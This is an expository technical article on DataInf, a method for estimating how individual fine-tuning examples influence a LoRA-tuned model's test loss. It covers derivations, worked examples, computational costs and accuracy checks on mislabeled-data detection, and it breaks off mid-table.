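# DataInf: estimating the influence of training examples on LoRA-tuned models

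## What an influence score measures and why it is expensive

DataInf is a formula for estimating how much each example in a fine-tuning dataset raised or lowered a model's loss on test data that the user picks. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts. Yongchan Kwon of Columbia University and Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou of Stanford University introduced the formula in *DataInf* (2023), which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2024. They intended it for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

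Influence scores are used to find which training examples made a model behave as it does. For example, someone whose classifier keeps getting one kind of sentence wrong may suspect bad labels in the training data and want to know where to look. The obvious way to check one example is to delete it, retrain the model, and compare the test loss before and after. Checking 4,500 examples this way takes 4,500 training runs. The results are also noisy because the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of training, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*.

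Influence functions avoid the retraining but require inverting a very large matrix. DataInf avoids that inversion by approximating the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses, each of which has a simple formula.

### The influence function

The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, give it slightly more weight and work out how fast the trained model changes. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. With $n$ examples, and extra weight $\varepsilon$ on example $k$, training would produce

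$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_k(\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one per parameter) is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_k = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k.$$

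Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. To get from parameters to test loss, multiply by $v$, the gradient of the test loss (averaged, if there are several test examples):

$$\mathcal{I}(k) = -\,v^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k.$$

This is the influence of example $k$: minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient.

A negative influence means that giving a training example more weight lowers the test loss. Suppose a sentiment classifier is tested on a review labeled "negative", and a similarly worded training review has the same label. More weight on the training review makes the model more likely to predict "negative" for both, so the influence is negative. If an annotator had mislabeled the training review "positive", more weight on it would make the model more likely to predict "positive" for both, which would raise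 the test loss, so the influence would be positive. In a model with one parameter, a test gradient of 2, a Hessian of 4 and a training gradient of 3 give an influence of $-2 \times \tfrac14 \times 3 = -1.5$. Deleting an example is the same as changing its weight by $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so with 1,000 training examples the formula predicts that deletion would raise the test loss by about 0.0015.

The sign of an influence score is easy to get wrong because sources use different conventions. Kwon and colleagues keep the minus sign, as Koh and Liang did. Sindlinger and colleagues score the effect of removing an example, which reverses the sign. The summary of DataInf by appliedAI defines influence without the minus sign but includes it in the final DataInf formula. Anyone comparing rankings from two programs should first check which end of each list holds the helpful examples.

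The inverse Hessian makes an influence score more than a similarity score. Koh and Liang say it measures the "resistance" of the other training points. Giving a training example slightly more weight moves the parameters a long way if its gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains, but only a little if thousands of other examples constrain that direction.

### What the derivation assumes

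The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that the model is at that lowest point. A fine-tuned network's loss is not strongly convex, because its surface has flat directions and directions that curve downward. The model is usually not at a lowest point either, because people generally stop training before the loss has settled.

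The formula can still be informative before training converges. Koh and Liang tested it on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the matrix invertible. The predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured after removing examples and training further. This is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and they checked only the 100 most influential examples.

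For larger networks, the score is probably better understood as measuring how sensitive the finished model is to an example. It is weaker evidence about what a model trained from scratch without the example would have done. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) describes a result by Juhan Bae and colleagues that, with the usual repairs to the Hessian, the formula approximates the effect of starting from the finished model and nudging it toward the example, with penalties that keep its parameters and its outputs on the training data near their present values. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar interpretation without assuming convexity or convergence. It considers training the finished model a little further, with and without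 the example. Its version of the formula contains an extra term for a model that is not yet at a minimum, which existing methods drop.

### From the Hessian to "exact influence"

Kwon and colleagues do not approximate the formula above directly. They first make three changes to it, all of them common in the literature.

**Gradients in place of second derivatives.** Second derivatives are expensive, so the Hessian gives way to the gradient second-moment matrix, the average over training examples of each gradient times its own transpose:

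$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell_i\, \nabla\ell_i^\top.$$

The justification is an identity from the statistician M. S. Bartlett. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as the usual cross-entropy loss is, the expected Hessian equals the expected product of the gradient with itself. But the expectation is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, while $G$ uses the labels in the dataset.

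For example, suppose a yes/no classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw output is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, whatever the label. The squared gradient is 0.0025 if the label is "yes" and 0.9025 if it is "no", so it is either 19 times too small or 19 times too large. If 5% of the labels on such examples are "no", matching the model's predicted probability, the squared gradient averages exactly 0.0475. If 20% are "no", perhaps because someone corrupted the data, it averages 0.1825, nearly four times the second derivative. Klochkov and Liu note that the two matrices differ in general, though people may use them interchangeably when the labels carry little noise.

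Many other attribution methods use the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but discards the curvature of the network. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that, for losses of this kind, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the version of $G$ with labels drawn from the model. The DataInf matrix therefore involves two approximations to the Hessian, since it discards the network's curvature and also uses the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model.

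$G$ is a sum of $n$ matrices of rank one, so its rank is at most $n$, and $G$ has no inverse when the model has more parameters than training examples. Damping fixes this by adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry. Wei and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalizing large changes in the parameters, which suits a formula that is only valid for small changes.

With too much damping, the inverse retains little of the information in $G$. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the matrix was built from 32 examples in a space of roughly 600 million dimensions. Applying the damped inverse barely changed the direction of the test gradient, with an alignment of 0.987 between the two. This should be less of a problem for DataInf because its matrix includes every training example it scores, but the choice of $\lambda$ still matters.

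The third change drops all the entries of $G$ that link parameters in different layers, leaving one block $G_l$ per layer. Each block can then be inverted separately, and the influence is a sum over layers. This assumes that changing one layer's parameters does not change the gradient of the loss with respect to another layer's parameters. The assumption is false in a deep network, and the issue is how much error it introduces.

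*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy influence scores lose at each step from the true Hessian to a crude approximation, using small networks trained to recognize 8×8 images of digits. It measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the outputs that influence scores predict for models retrained on random subsets of the data and the outputs those models give. In an eight-layer network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data), the switch to Gauss–Newton accounted for about 72% of the total drop in LDS and the layer blocks for 13%. After 1,000 epochs, near convergence, the figures were 5% and 47%. These networks were not transformers, and the experiment did not cover the further step to observed labels, so the percentages are at most a rough guide to fine-tuned language models.

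With all three changes in place, the formula is

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l^\top \left(G_l + \lambda_l I\right)^{-1} \nabla_l\, \ell_k,$$

where $v_l$ and $\nabla_l \ell_k$ are the parts of the test and training gradients that belong to layer $l$. Kwon and colleagues call the result of computing this with a true matrix inverse "Exact", and exact influence has that meaning from here on. It is exact only relative to this formula. A method that matches it perfectly inherits every assumption above, and could still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes the example and retrains.

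### LoRA and the size of the matrix

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weights of the original model. It adds the product of two smaller matrices, one $m \times r$ and one $r \times m$, to a frozen $m \times m$ weight matrix, and trains only those two matrices. The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 16.

Among other models, Kwon and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They applied LoRA to the value matrix in each of its 24 attention layers. The model has a width of 1,024, so a full value matrix holds $1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ numbers. At rank 4, the two thin matrices together hold $2 \times 4 \times 1{,}024 = 8{,}192$. (The appliedAI summary gives the count as $rm$, which covers only one of the two.) Over 24 layers, LoRA adds 196,608 parameters, about 0.06% of the model.

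| Parameters covered | Number of parameters | Entries in the matrix to invert |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 355 million | about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| One full value matrix | 1,048,576 | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| LoRA at rank 4, one layer | 8,192 | about $6.7 \times 10^{7}$ |

Only the matrix in the last row is small enough to be practical. At four bytes per entry, the matrix for one LoRA layer takes about 270 megabytes, while the matrix for a full value matrix would take more than four terabytes. But the LoRA layer has more parameters than there were training examples (4,500) in two of the DataInf experiments, so its matrix still needs damping.

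The matrix is also still slow to invert. For a layer with $d$ parameters, building the matrix takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations and inverting it takes $d^3$, so doubling the LoRA rank means eight times as many operations for the inversion. Kwon and colleagues needed 11,279 seconds, a little over three hours, to compute exact influence for 4,500 examples at rank 4 on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. At rank 8, on a different dataset, it took more than 18 hours. A GPU can do the arithmetic for the rank-4 case far faster than that, so much of the time is probably due to the implementation, though the cubic growth is a problem for any implementation.

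The matrix can still be too large to handle when the calculation is restricted to LoRA parameters. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model with rank-8 LoRA on four matrices per layer, which leaves about 1.2 million trainable parameters. A single matrix covering all of them would have over a trillion entries, and the paper uses an iterative solver instead.

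### LiSSA

There is no need for the inverse matrix itself. It is enough to know the vector $(G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1} v_l$. One can compute that once for a given test set and then take its dot product with each training gradient. LiSSA approximates this vector by repetition. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, devised it for convex optimization, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. Writing $M$ for the damped matrix, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

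$$r_j = v + (I - M)\, r_{j-1}.$$

If the sequence converges to $r$, then $r = v + r - Mr$, so $Mr = v$ and $r is the required vector. The sequence is guaranteed to converge when no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds 1. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions.) For example, if $M$ is the number 0.5 and $v = 1$, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the right answer, 2. If $M = 3$, the sequence is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, moving further from the right answer, 1/3.

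The standard remedy is to multiply $M$ by a small scaling factor, which slows convergence. Klochkov and Liu calculated the number of steps needed for several full models, using Gauss–Newton matrices and a damping of 5. They recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and at least 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B, whose largest eigenvalue they estimate at about 5,600. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023). Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for 10 steps in their comparisons. LoRA layers are much smaller than full models and their eigenvalues may allow faster convergence, so the recommended counts do not apply directly. Still, 10 looks low, and this may partly explain why LiSSA performed poorly in those comparisons.

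If heavy scaling brings the matrix close to zero, each of the first few steps just adds another copy of $v$, and the result after 10 steps is roughly $11v$. The training examples then rank the same as they would without the matrix. This is probably why Kwon and colleagues found that LiSSA gave the same results as the simpler baseline below after they rescaled the gradients on their larger models.

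### The gradient dot product

The cheapest option is to leave out the inverse matrix and score each example by

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l^\top\, \nabla_l\, \ell_k.$$

An example counts as helpful if its gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient. Kwon and colleagues call this scoring method "Hessian-free"; it is also called Grad-Dot, or TracIn when TracIn uses only the final model. Wei and colleagues justify it separately, deriving it as the first-order approximation to training the finished model a little further. The exact formula also approaches it, up to a constant factor, as damping grows.

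Gradient similarity doesn't discount directions that many examples share, as influence does. Up to a constant factor, the damped inverse used for influence multiplies the part of a gradient along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $\lambda/(\mu + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. That part keeps about 1% of its size if the eigenvalue is 100 times the damping, and about 99% if it is a hundredth of the damping. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in language models the suppressed directions carry general features such as sentence structure, while the remaining ones carry more specific content. In their test of ten factual sentences and ten paraphrases on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, unrelated sentences generally looked more alike by gradient similarity than by influence. The test was small, and the interpretation is partly speculative.

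Koh and Liang give a clearer example with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for recognizing a test 7, and every training 1 appeared harmful. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

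## Computing DataInf scores step by step

DataInf starts from the exact influence formula and replaces only the inverse Hessian with an approximation. The scores then take little compute, but the approximation is rough and can reverse the order of two training examples.

### Deriving the formula

Take one layer with $d$ parameters. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to those parameters, $v$ for the test gradient and $\lambda$ for the layer's damping. Exact influence needs the inverse of an average. Kwon and colleagues swap the two operations, inverting each term first and averaging afterwards:

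$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)\right)^{-1} \approx \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

The two sides generally differ. For the numbers 1 and 4, the inverse of the average is $1/2.5 = 0.4$, while the average of the inverses is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. appliedAI calls the right-hand side a "very coarse substitute" for the left.

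The advantage of the right-hand side is that each term is easy to invert. The matrix $g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I$ multiplies vectors along $g_i$ by $\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2$ and vectors perpendicular to $g_i$ by $\lambda$. The inverse has to divide by the same amounts, and this matrix does so:

$$\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

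It is a special case of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one matrix. Substituting it into the influence formula and summing over layers gives the DataInf score, which is equation 5 in the paper with its terms rearranged:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{DataInf}}(k) = -\sum_{l} \frac{1}{\lambda_l}\left(v_l^\top g_{l,k} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{(v_l^\top g_{l,i})\,(g_{l,i}^\top g_{l,k})}{\lambda_l + \lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2}\right).$$

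The first term in the brackets is the gradient dot product, and the second is a correction. DataInf projects the test gradient onto each training example's gradient, with damping slightly shrinking each projection. It then averages these projections and subtracts the average from the test gradient. The score is the dot product of this adjusted test gradient and the gradient of the training example being scored, divided by the damping and negated.

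### The procedure

Taken literally, equation 5 needs a dot product for every pair of training examples, which means about ten million pairs per layer for 4,500 examples. Algorithm 1 of Kwon and colleagues avoids this by computing the adjusted test vector first:

1. For every layer, compute the gradient of the loss on each training example. Compute the test gradients as well, and average them to get $v_l$.
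2. Set each layer's damping to 0.1 times the mean squared gradient entry in that layer:
$$\lambda_l = \frac{0.1}{n d_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2.$$
3. Compute $c_{l,i} = v_l^\top g_{l,i} / (\lambda_l + \lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2)$ for each training example, and form the adjusted test vector
$$r_l = \frac{1}{n\lambda_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_l - c_{l,i}\, g_{l,i}\right).$$
4. Score each training example by $-\sum_l r_l^\top g_{l,k}$. The most negative scores belong to the most helpful examples.

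Step 1 computes a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training only requires the average gradient of a batch. The simplest way to get these separate gradients is to process one example at a time.

### Two examples by hand

Suppose a layer has two parameters and there are two training examples, with gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The test gradient is $(1,1)$. The mean squared gradient entry is $(4+0+0+1)/4 = 1.25$, so $\lambda = 0.1 \times 1.25 = 0.125$.

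Exact influence uses the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, which has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Damping adds 0.125 to each diagonal entry, giving 2.125 and 0.625. The first example scores $-2/2.125 = -0.94$ and the second scores $-1/0.625 = -1.60$. The second is more helpful, even though its gradient is half as long, because the data constrain its direction less.

For DataInf, $c_1 = 2/4.125 = 0.485$ and $c_2 = 1/1.125 = 0.889$. The average of $c_1 g_1$ and $c_2 g_2$ is $(0.485, 0.444)$. Subtracting this from $(1,1)$ leaves $(0.515, 0.556)$, and dividing by 0.125 gives $r = (4.12, 4.44)$. The scores are $-8.24$ and $-4.44$, so DataInf ranks the first example as more helpful, the opposite of the exact order. The adjusted test vector points in almost the same direction as the original, so DataInf gives the same order as the dot product.

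The problem comes from inverting each term separately. The second example's gradient has no component in the first direction, so the inverse of its term is $1/\lambda = 8$ in that direction. Averaging this with the first example's 0.24 gives 4.12, but the exact value is 0.47.

In the second case, the training gradients are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the test gradient is $(3,1)$, and the damping rule gives $\lambda = 0.5$. The training gradients have the same large first component and differ only in the second. DataInf removes most of the shared component from the test gradient, which changes from $(3,1)$ to $(0.43, 0.90)$ before the division by $\lambda$.

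| | Case (a), first example | Case (a), second example | Case (b), first example | Case (b), second example | Ratio in case (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | −0.94 | −1.60 | −1.61 | −0.28 | 5.75 |
| DataInf | −8.24 | −4.44 | −4.38 | −0.76 | 5.75 |
| Dot product | −2 | −1 | −10 | −8 | 1.25 |

The DataInf scores in case (b) are 2.7 times too large, but their ratio is exactly right. This is because the gradients are two-dimensional and have equal length, so the two eigenvalues of $G$ add up to the squared length of a gradient, which makes the DataInf matrix an exact multiple of the true inverse. With three or more dimensions, or gradients of unequal length, the ratio is generally not exact.

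### What the correction can change

Equation 5 also limits how much DataInf can correct. The argument here is a derivation from the formula and not a result that Kwon and colleagues state. For one layer, the DataInf matrix is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,(I - P), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

Each eigenvalue of $P$ is the fraction by which DataInf shrinks the test gradient along the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to the average of $\lVert g_i\rVert^2/(\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2)$, which is less than 1. DataInf can therefore shrink the gradient by half or more along at most one eigenvector, and by a tenth or more along at most nine. In a layer with thousands of parameters, it leaves the gradient almost unchanged along nearly all of them, as the dot product does.

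Exact influence has no such limit. The LoRA layers in the rank-4 RoBERTa experiments have $d = 8{,}192$ parameters. Suppose for simplicity that all training gradients in such a layer have the same length, and that one direction accounts for a share $p$ of the total squared gradient. Relative to a direction with no training gradient, exact influence under the 0.1 damping rule keeps $1/(1 + 10dp)$ of the test gradient along this direction, while DataInf keeps about $1 - p$.

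| Share of squared gradient in the direction | Exact influence keeps | DataInf keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 11% | 99.99% |

The dot product keeps 100% in every row. DataInf should therefore improve on it most when one or a few directions dominate the training gradients, as might happen when every example uses the same prompt template. If the gradients spread over hundreds of directions, DataInf can reweight those directions only slightly, even when exact influence would reweight them substantially.

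DataInf also differs from the dot product in how it weights layers. Equation 5 divides each layer's contribution by $\lambda_l$, which is proportional to that layer's mean squared gradient. Suppose the training and test gradients are both ten times longer in one layer than in another of the same size. The plain dot product then gives the layer with longer gradients about 100 times as much weight, while DataInf weights the two about equally. Some of DataInf's advantage over the dot product could come from this reweighting. An easy way to check would be to compare DataInf with a dot product that divides each layer's contribution by the same $\lambda_l$.

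The swap can overestimate but never underestimate, because the average of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average. In the example with two numbers, the first is 0.625 and the second is 0.4. For matrices, "never smaller" means that, for every vector $w$, $w^\top A w$ is at least as large when $A$ is the average of the inverses as when $A$ is the inverse of the average. An overestimate by the same factor in every direction would not affect a ranking. In case (a), though, DataInf overestimates the matrix by a factor of 8.8 in the first direction and 2.8 in the second, and this difference reverses the order.

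### The error bound

Kwon and colleagues bound the error from the swap in their Theorem 1. They measure the error by the spectral norm of the difference between the two sides of the approximation, which is the most that this difference can stretch a vector of length one. If the gradient entries and the damping are bounded, this norm grows no faster than $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the layer.

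The proof writes $S_i = g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I$, with average $\bar S$, and expands each inverse around $\bar S$. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations $S_i - \bar S$ average to zero. This leaves squared deviations, multiplied by at most $2/\lambda^3$. The size of each deviation is at most the sum of the traces (diagonal sums) of $S_i$ and $\bar S$. Each trace has $d$ bounded entries, so their sum is at most $Cd$ for some constant $C$. Therefore

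$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i^{-1} - \bar S^{-1}\right\rVert_2 \le \frac{2C^2 d^2}{\lambda^3}.$$

With $C$ held fixed, halving the damping makes the bound eight times larger. Kwon and colleagues conclude that DataInf is particularly suitable for LoRA, whose layers are small, but they acknowledge that the bound may be pessimistic.

The theorem's bound is very loose. The eigenvalues of both inverses lie between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so their difference never exceeds $1/\lambda$, however large the layer is. The theorem's bound is always weaker than this because each trace includes $\lambda d$ from the damping, which makes $C$ at least $2\lambda$ and the bound at least $8d^2/\lambda$. The theorem is consistent with the advice to use small layers, but it doesn't prove that DataInf is accurate on them. A better reason for the advice is that exact influence shrinks a direction by a factor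 of $1 + 10dp$, which grows with the size of the layer, while DataInf's shrinkage hardly depends on size.

*HYPERINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) treats the quadratic error as a serious weakness and proposes a rival method that approximates the inverse by repeated matrix multiplication. In a synthetic test, Zhou, Fan and Jaggi replaced the gradients with random vectors of 512 to 4,096 dimensions, set the damping to 0.01, and measured the error in the product of the inverse matrix and a vector. DataInf's error increased with dimension.

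This test measured the size of the error but not its effect on rankings, so it is less damaging than it looks. With 12,800 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the data constrain every direction about equally, so the correct answer is roughly $v$. Equation 5 gives roughly $100v$, which is about 100 times too large but would rank training examples in much the same order. The gradients of a real model are spread far less evenly across directions, so this test doesn't show how well DataInf ranks real examples.

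### Choosing the settings

Influence methods can be very sensitive to the damping term $\lambda$. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did not test DataInf, but in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* they found that raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one variant, which used an iterative solver. The best settings also varied across datasets and models. Tuning takes a lot of compute because LDS requires retraining, and they retrained 50 models for each experiment.

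DataInf is probably less sensitive than exact influence to the damping within a layer. For the 8,192-parameter layer, the 0.1 rule makes $\lambda$ about 1/80,000 of a typical squared gradient length. Making $\lambda$ ten times larger or smaller would barely change $P$, and would mainly multiply the whole layer's contribution by a constant. But examples that the model already fits well can have tiny gradients, and damping determines how much these count in $P$. The ratio of damping between layers also matters, because it sets the layers' relative weight.

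In dattri, a software library of attribution methods, the DataInf class takes a single regularization value that defaults to 0, according to TRAIS Lab's documentation page, *Attributors*. Equation 5 divides by $\lambda$, so the user should set a positive value. Using one value for all layers also gives the layers different relative weights than Kwon and colleagues' rule does.

A score only covers effects that pass through the chosen parameters. For the language model Llama-2-13B-chat, Kwon and colleagues used the LoRA matrices attached to the query and value matrices. The dattri class uses all of the model's parameters unless the user names layers, so it makes sense to name the LoRA matrices for a LoRA-tuned model.

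DataInf can score a training example against one test example or an average of several. Because the adjusted test vector is linear in $v$, the score for an average of test examples is the average of their separate scores, provided the damping stays the same. Averaging is useful for finding training examples that are harmful overall, such as mislabeled ones, but it can hide the effects of a training example that helps with half of the test set and hurts the other half.

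Separate scores are the natural choice for explaining a single output. In *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead used them to choose which worked examples to put in a language model's prompt for each question. They write the influence formula with the minus sign but describe positive scores as helpful, the reverse of the convention in DataInf.

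**Storing or recomputing gradients.** With 196,608 LoRA parameters at four bytes each, one RoBERTa gradient takes about 0.8 megabytes, and 4,500 of them take 3.5 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-13B has about 6.6 million parameters, so each gradient takes 26 megabytes and 100,000 examples would need 2.6 terabytes. Recomputing gradients as needed avoids this storage but takes three passes over the training data: one to set the damping, one to form the adjusted test vectors and one to compute the scores. Test examples that arrive later need two more passes, so it is better to process all test examples together.

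### Cost

Kwon and colleagues compare costs for a network with $L$ layers of $D$ parameters each and $n$ training examples. Ignoring constant factors, the counts are:

| Method | Operations | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | $nD^2L + D^3L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA, storing the matrix | $nD^2L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA, accelerated | $nDL$ | $D$ |
| DataInf | $nDL$ | $D$ |

Kwon and colleagues' main comparison lists only the slower form of LiSSA, but a footnote gives the accelerated form, which they used in their experiments. To multiply $G$ by a vector $r$ without building the matrix, the accelerated form computes $g_i(g_i^\top r)$ for each example and averages the results. This requires computation of the same order as DataInf. However, LiSSA repeats the calculation at every iteration, while DataInf forms its adjusted vector once. With 10 iterations, DataInf should therefore be several times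 faster, and it was in their experiments.

The table doesn't include the number of iterations or the amount of data each one uses. TRAIS Lab's *Hessian, HVP, and IHVP* gives dattri's defaults for LiSSA as 5,000 steps and one training example per step. This is roughly one pass over 5,000 examples, but the estimate is noisier.

The memory figures leave out stored gradients, which add $nDL$ numbers if the user keeps them all. Zhou and colleagues also give a higher operation count for DataInf on LoRA layers, with a term that grows as the square of the layer's size. That count would be right for a program that multiplied a full matrix by a vector, but Algorithm 1 uses only dot products and vector sums, so the lower count fits it better.

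Even a linear amount of computation can be too much for a large dataset. *Speeding up TDA with GraSS* (2025), a slide deck on gradient compression, groups DataInf with LiSSA among methods that avoid a large matrix inverse but tend to be slow and hard to scale. DataInf still needs a full-length gradient for every training example, and a new adjusted vector for every test example the user wants to score separately.

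## Checking accuracy and finding mislabeled data

The errors in DataInf's approximation only matter if they change how real training examples rank. Kwon and colleagues checked this by computing DataInf and exact influence scores for the same fine-tuned models and correlating them. Most of the other evidence comes from using DataInf to find mislabeled training data, where results from different groups are mixed.

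### Agreement with exact influence

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA on four yes/no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In MRPC the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in SST-2 whether a sentence is positive or negative. Their appendix lists the fourth task as WNLI, an inference task, but Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), who reused their code, list it as QNLI in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*. QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Kwon and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random, tried LoRA ranks 1, 2 and 4, and ran everything 20 times.

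On MRPC at rank 1, DataInf had a correlation of 0.64 with exact influence, compared with 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf also had the highest correlation at the other ranks and on the other tasks, with or without flipped labels. Its correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Kwon and colleagues connect this to their Theorem 1, though a more direct explanation is that exact influence discounts more strongly in larger layers.

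A correlation of 0.64 is only moderate. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal, DataInf would rank a random pair of examples in the same order as exact influence about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.50 and 50% for guessing. About half of the examples in DataInf's top fifth would also be in the top fifth of the exact ranking. Real influence scores often include a few very large values, which can dominate a Pearson correlation (the kind used here), so the true overlap could be higher or lower. Multiplying all the DataInf scores by the same positive number would not change the correlation, so it doesn't show whether the scores are the right size.

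Kwon and colleagues could not run this check on their larger models because calculating exact influence required too much computation. At rank 8, each adapted matrix in Llama-2-13B has ten times as many LoRA parameters as the largest they checked in RoBERTa. If agreement continues to fall as size increases, it would be lower on Llama than on RoBERTa.

### Comparisons with further training and retraining

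Exact influence only approximates the effect of leaving an example out of training, and Kwon and colleagues did not compare individual scores with that effect. Wei and colleagues tested how well gradient-based scores in general predict the effect of training a finished model further with and without each example. They averaged over the randomness of training and subtracted the effect of further training alone. Simple gradient-similarity scores were sometimes very accurate at first but got worse as training continued. Influence-function scores were steadier but never matched the best accuracy of the simpler scores. So a method can approximate exact influence better than the dot product does and still be worse at predicting the effect of a little more training.

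Zhou and colleagues directly compared DataInf with retraining. For each of six GLUE tasks, they sorted the training examples by influence score, split them into five equal groups, and retrained the model without each group in turn. They correlated the groups' average scores with the changes in validation loss. DataInf's rank correlation ranged from −0.90 on SST-2 to 0.60 on RTE and averaged about 0.02. Zhou and colleagues' own method, HyperINF, averaged 0.57.

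This is weak evidence because there were only five groups per task. If scores were unrelated to the true effects, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would still occur one time in twelve. The SST-2 figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's mislabeled-data results, where DataInf did best on SST-2. Removing the group with the most wrong labels should have helped the model.

### Finding mislabeled examples

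Mislabeled examples should tend to have positive scores under the sign convention of Kwon and colleagues. The procedure for finding them is:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset, and set aside validation examples with trustworthy labels.
2. Average the validation gradients, and use DataInf to score every training example against this average.
3. Sort the examples from the most positive score to the most negative.
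4. Inspect the list from the top for as long as time allows, correct or remove the wrong labels, and retrain.

Kwon and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 on the same datasets with 20% of the labels flipped. They measured success by AUC, here the probability that a random mislabeled example scores above a random clean one. At rank 4, DataInf did significantly better than the dot product and LiSSA on all four tasks and about as well as exact influence. Results were similar at ranks 1, 2 and 8, although they left out exact influence at rank 8 because it took too long.

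DataInf sometimes even beat exact influence at finding mislabeled data. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this is because influence doesn't measure whether a label is wrong, and a correctly labeled but ambiguous example near the classifier's boundary can also have a large influence. They also suspect that damping may hurt exact influence. Another possible reason is that flipped labels produce large gradients, so exact influence may heavily discount some of the directions that would reveal them.

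### Later tests with flipped labels

Zhang and Amiri (2025) ran a similar test in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, with five runs per setting, and reported numerical AUC values. Their paper proposes a rival method, Dropout, which applies the influence formula with a true inverse to a small random selection of the gradient's entries. The compressed size in this test was 16.

| Method | MRPC, rank 2 | QNLI, rank 2 | QQP, rank 2 | SST-2, rank 2 | Mean, rank 2 | Mean, rank 8 |
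|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
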